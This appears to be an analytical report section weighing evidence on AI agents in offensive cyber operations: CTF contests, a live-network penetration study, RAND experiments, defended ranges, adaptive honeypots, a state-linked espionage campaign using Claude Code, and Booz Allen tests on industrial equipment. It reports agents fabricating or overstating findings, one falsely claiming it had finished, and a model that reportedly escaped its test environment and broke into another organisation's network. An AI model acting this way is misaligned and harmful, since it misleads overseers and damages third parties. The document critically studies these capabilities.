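Beyond passive simulations, agents have worked in a contest with human teams, on a live university network and in real intrusions. People took part in all of these, so some of what looks like an agent's judgment may have been a person's. To tell what the agent contributed, we need to know who chose the goals, who changed the plan when something failed and who checked the findings.

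### An industrial-security contest

More than 1,000 teams entered the Dragos OT CTF 2025, a 48-hour contest in the security of operational technology (OT), the computer systems that run physical equipment. Most of the 34 challenges involved analysing evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a suspicious program, rather than breaking into a network. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how their own agent, CAI, performed.

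CAI led the contest between hours 7 and 8 and finished sixth, with 32 challenges solved. It was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.4 hours. The paper reports that CAI reached that score 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams, but one of those teams took over 20 hours, which lowers the average speed. CAI was only about 3% faster than the fastest human team, which reached 10,000 points about ten minutes later.

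CAI scored its last points at hour 20.3, and its operators paused it at hour 24 with two challenges unsolved. Nobody solved one of them, and only the three best human teams solved the other, Moot Force, which was worth 1,000 points and was the hardest challenge that anyone solved. CAI tried several approaches to Moot Force, with some human help, but none worked. CAI's speed had brought it level with the eventual winner at hour 24, when both had 18,900 points, but the winner solved another 1,000-point challenge on the second day.

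A second day might have helped CAI too. According to the paper, the team paused the agent because they had planned to limit active play to 24 hours and because they judged that the remaining challenges needed specialist knowledge or creative insight that it lacked. If that judgment was right, CAI probably lost very little by pausing.

CAI also read every available hint for each challenge it attempted, and accepted the point deductions. The published scores leave these deductions out, so its true lead may have been smaller. In one challenge, a hint pointed towards a simple text search, and CAI found the flag within about 90 seconds of receiving the file. This shows that it can follow a clue quickly, but is little evidence of how it investigates without one.

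The organisers set the goals and their server checked every flag, so a false finding couldn't score. People on CAI's team fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and sometimes guided the agent, so a change of plan could have come from them or from the agent. Alias Robotics, the company behind the paper, makes CAI and features the contest in its *Case Studies*. The organisers' scoring limits how much the company's interest in CAI could distort the result, but the team still chose which comparisons to emphasise.

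### Ten professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested an agent called ARTEMIS against ten professionals on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in use at the time. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours.

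ARTEMIS is a harness in which a supervising model keeps notes and a task list, and starts subagents to follow separate leads. Another module checks findings before ARTEMIS submits them. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout, and another that combined several supervising models with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. They scored each participant by adding up two values for every weakness found:

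$$\text{score} = \sum_i (T_i + W_i)$$

Here $T_i$ measures how hard the weakness was to find and exploit, and $W_i$ measures its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. The table shows some of the 15 participants that found anything.

| Rank | Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
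| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but its exact rank depends on the scoring. It would have come third if only complexity had counted, and the professional in fourth place would have won on severity alone. The researchers ran each version once and say that their samples are too small for statistical tests. They were also testing their own system. The professional who came first had studied the network from outside before timing began.

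According to the study's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The GPT-5 version, which cost $18 an hour, came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The researchers set the boundaries of the test, but ARTEMIS chose which machines to target, so this is better evidence about choosing targets than CTFExplorer, where the harness queued every service. The other agents did much worse on such an open-ended task. Codex reported that it had finished in under 20 minutes. Incalmo, which had done well on test networks, stalled during its initial reconnaissance of this one and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task plan.

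GPT-5 also did much better in ARTEMIS than in Codex or CyAgent, although ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored about the same on Cybench's short puzzles (48.6% and 45.9%). The choice of harness may therefore matter much more in a long search than on a short puzzle, though one run of each isn't enough to measure how much.

### False findings and missed weaknesses

The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 reports in total, of which seven were invalid. The professionals submitted 71, of which two were invalid. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. ARTEMIS had a module that was supposed to catch such errors, but it missed these seven.

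In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had returned a code meaning success, but it had also sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, as it did after any failed attempt. ARTEMIS had a guess and took an action to check it, but this was not a hypothesis test because the response it relied on would have looked the same if the guess was wrong.

ARTEMIS also tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals looked for ways to build on what they had found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, struggled with the interface and missed that weakness, though it reported minor faults in the same tool.

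Text commands helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Both versions exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on because its web page wouldn't load in modern browsers. ARTEMIS wasn't using a browser, so its success doesn't show that it persisted past an obstacle.

To learn why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, the researchers asked the GPT-5 version to look for four of them with five levels of hints. It found each one at least once and succeeded in eight of 20 attempts. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. But it found the remote-control weakness when told only which machine to examine, and missed it with the most detailed hint. With one attempt per weakness at each level, some of these differences are probably luck.

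University staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that their defences would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS therefore worked on a real network without facing the response that a real attacker would.

### Novices with chatbots and researchers with agents

In an earlier experiment, RAND gave people up to eight hours to solve a set of CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Participants generally struggled, the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. For its 2026 study, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total.

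RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. But its researchers ran the agent themselves, so they are inferring this from how little they told it. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in mainly when a process hung. Novices might still choose an unsuitable target or fail to notice a false result. CTF challenges don't test for either problem, because they supply a goal and a flag that confirms success.

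The models in the second experiment were more capable than the chatbots in the first. They could also act on their own, while the chatbots could only advise a person who carried out the steps. The results don't show how much each difference contributed. The agent chose the steps in the second experiment, so little of its success came from human planning.

RAND also saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. This may count as research, but it also means the second model's success was not independent of the first's. Testers comparing models have to restore the target between runs, or the later model may get credit for the earlier model's work.

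The same thing could happen outside a test. If an organisation only partly repairs a system after an attack, another agent could use what remains to get in with less effort than a benchmark would suggest. RAND adds that this could make it harder to work out who was responsible.

### Active defenders

RAND argues that tests now need defenders who can detect an attack and counter it. Zero Energy had no such defenders. RAND accepts that these tests cost more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A good result could mean either that the agent adapted or that the defenders were slow.

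*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares the same networks with and without defending agents. In its most successful tests, on networks of six and 30 machines, a defender cut the share of flags captured from 100% to zero. Those sessions lasted only an hour, and the defenders spent the first three to 15 minutes strengthening the machines. Much of their success may have come from closing weaknesses early rather than responding to the attacker's moves. An attacker with more time might also have found another route.

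Quick detection wasn't enough to protect a simulated company network. A small model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because it failed to replace credentials and locked itself out. An attacker could look skilled against this defender without changing its plan. The study comes from Alias Robotics and a company that sells cyber ranges, so both have an interest in the idea.

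Other tests use similar agents to attack and defend. In the contests that *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes, each team ran one agent to attack its opponents and another to defend its own systems, both with Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, earlier contests of this type showed no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders. This comparison helps in judging which side benefits more from AI, but it doesn't show whether either agent responded to the other.

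Liu and colleagues included a simulated defender in some of the AgentCyberRange networks that reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins. This gives the agent a reason to think before it guesses. Some networks also had antivirus software. When the software removed an agent's code, the agent could alter the code and quickly regain access. This is adaptation, but altering blocked code is a standard response, so it is weaker evidence of a new strategy.

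The same agents repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract attackers, and left warnings in the logs. They adapted to an obstacle that stopped them but were less attentive to signs that they were revealing their presence. The networks differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores doesn't measure how much the simulated defender reduced success.

A decoy can also exploit an agent's ability to adapt. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a honeypot that changes its responses as an agent attacks it, and tests it on eight agents. Ordinary honeypots mostly give fixed responses. A honeypot that keeps supplying plausible new evidence could lead an agent to revise its plan repeatedly without getting closer to a real system. A grader who counted changes of plan would rate such a run highly. Against an active defender, a good agent also has to test whether the evidence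 is genuine.

### An espionage campaign

Real attackers don't publish their traces, but an AI company can see how they use its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

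Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which show that people could not have directed every step. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. By time alone, the person's share of the work would be about 1% to 14%.

People chose the organisations to attack. They also decided whether to move from gathering information to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. The amount of work the agents did therefore doesn't show how much they decided. In a few minutes, a person could stop an attack or approve hours of further work.

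Between these decisions, Claude did a good deal of research. It mapped unfamiliar networks and worked out which systems the stolen credentials opened, and later actions depended on the results. As with PentestGPT v2, some changes of plan may have come from the harness rather than the model. The attackers' harness tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and adjusted later requests based on what Claude had found.

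The attackers also had to check Claude's findings, which it frequently overstated and occasionally made up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false finding does more damage in a long attack, where the agent may base its next steps on it, than in a CTF task, where the scoring software rejects a wrong flag.

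A few successes among about 30 targets don't show much adaptability either, because some of the organisations may have been easier to attack. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, publicly available security tools. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimates against the records, and the company could see only what the attackers did with Claude. The attackers also used 2025 models, which are well behind the current frontier.

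A later case suggests a similar division of labour. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations that the security company Dragos reported in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, which helped choose a target within the networks by identifying a system at a water utility as a possible route to industrial equipment. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment, and Dragos found that the AI had not created any new kind of attack.

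In at least one incident, an agent entered a network that nobody had directed it to. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, a model discovered new weaknesses, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The discovery of new weaknesses is stronger evidence of independent research than anything in the espionage campaign.

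### Tests on industrial equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested leading models on a replica of a factory's systems that had hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. According to Pogorelec, the models met all eight of the firm's goals. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. The firm may have counted a goal as met even if it took several attempts.

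Booz Allen's staff chose the goals and told the models which parts of the network they could attack, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance about industrial systems. The models had to pause for human approval before they moved anything physical. They worked out how to reach that point themselves, so the approval requirement limits what they could do more than it weakens the evidence about how they investigated.

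Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, says the models "adapted when blocked". Pogorelec gives an example that fits the definition used here. A model tried to change what operators saw on their screens but edited the wrong version of the display. It detected that nothing had changed, found the version in use and edited that instead. Pogorelec mentions no human help with the correction.

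The correction was fairly easy because the failure was obvious and the right version was available. The models also relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own ways of communicating, which a skilled engineer could have used. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, which often switched methods or found another route, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a security team that kept closing routes. Pogorelec concludes that the main change was speed, because one run combined work that had taken several specialists days.

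Booz Allen profits from concern about such attacks, so it has a reason to present both the threat and its remedy as impressive. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the firm has a new product for defence against AI attackers, and that the firm's defensive playbooks cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing.

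In a separate test, Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models from the network's logs rather than the models' own reports, which guards against exaggeration. All but one got into the network, but only Claude Mythos completed every stage of the attack. Scoring from logs would also have shown that the credentials claimed in the espionage campaign didn't work and that the login ARTEMIS reported had failed.
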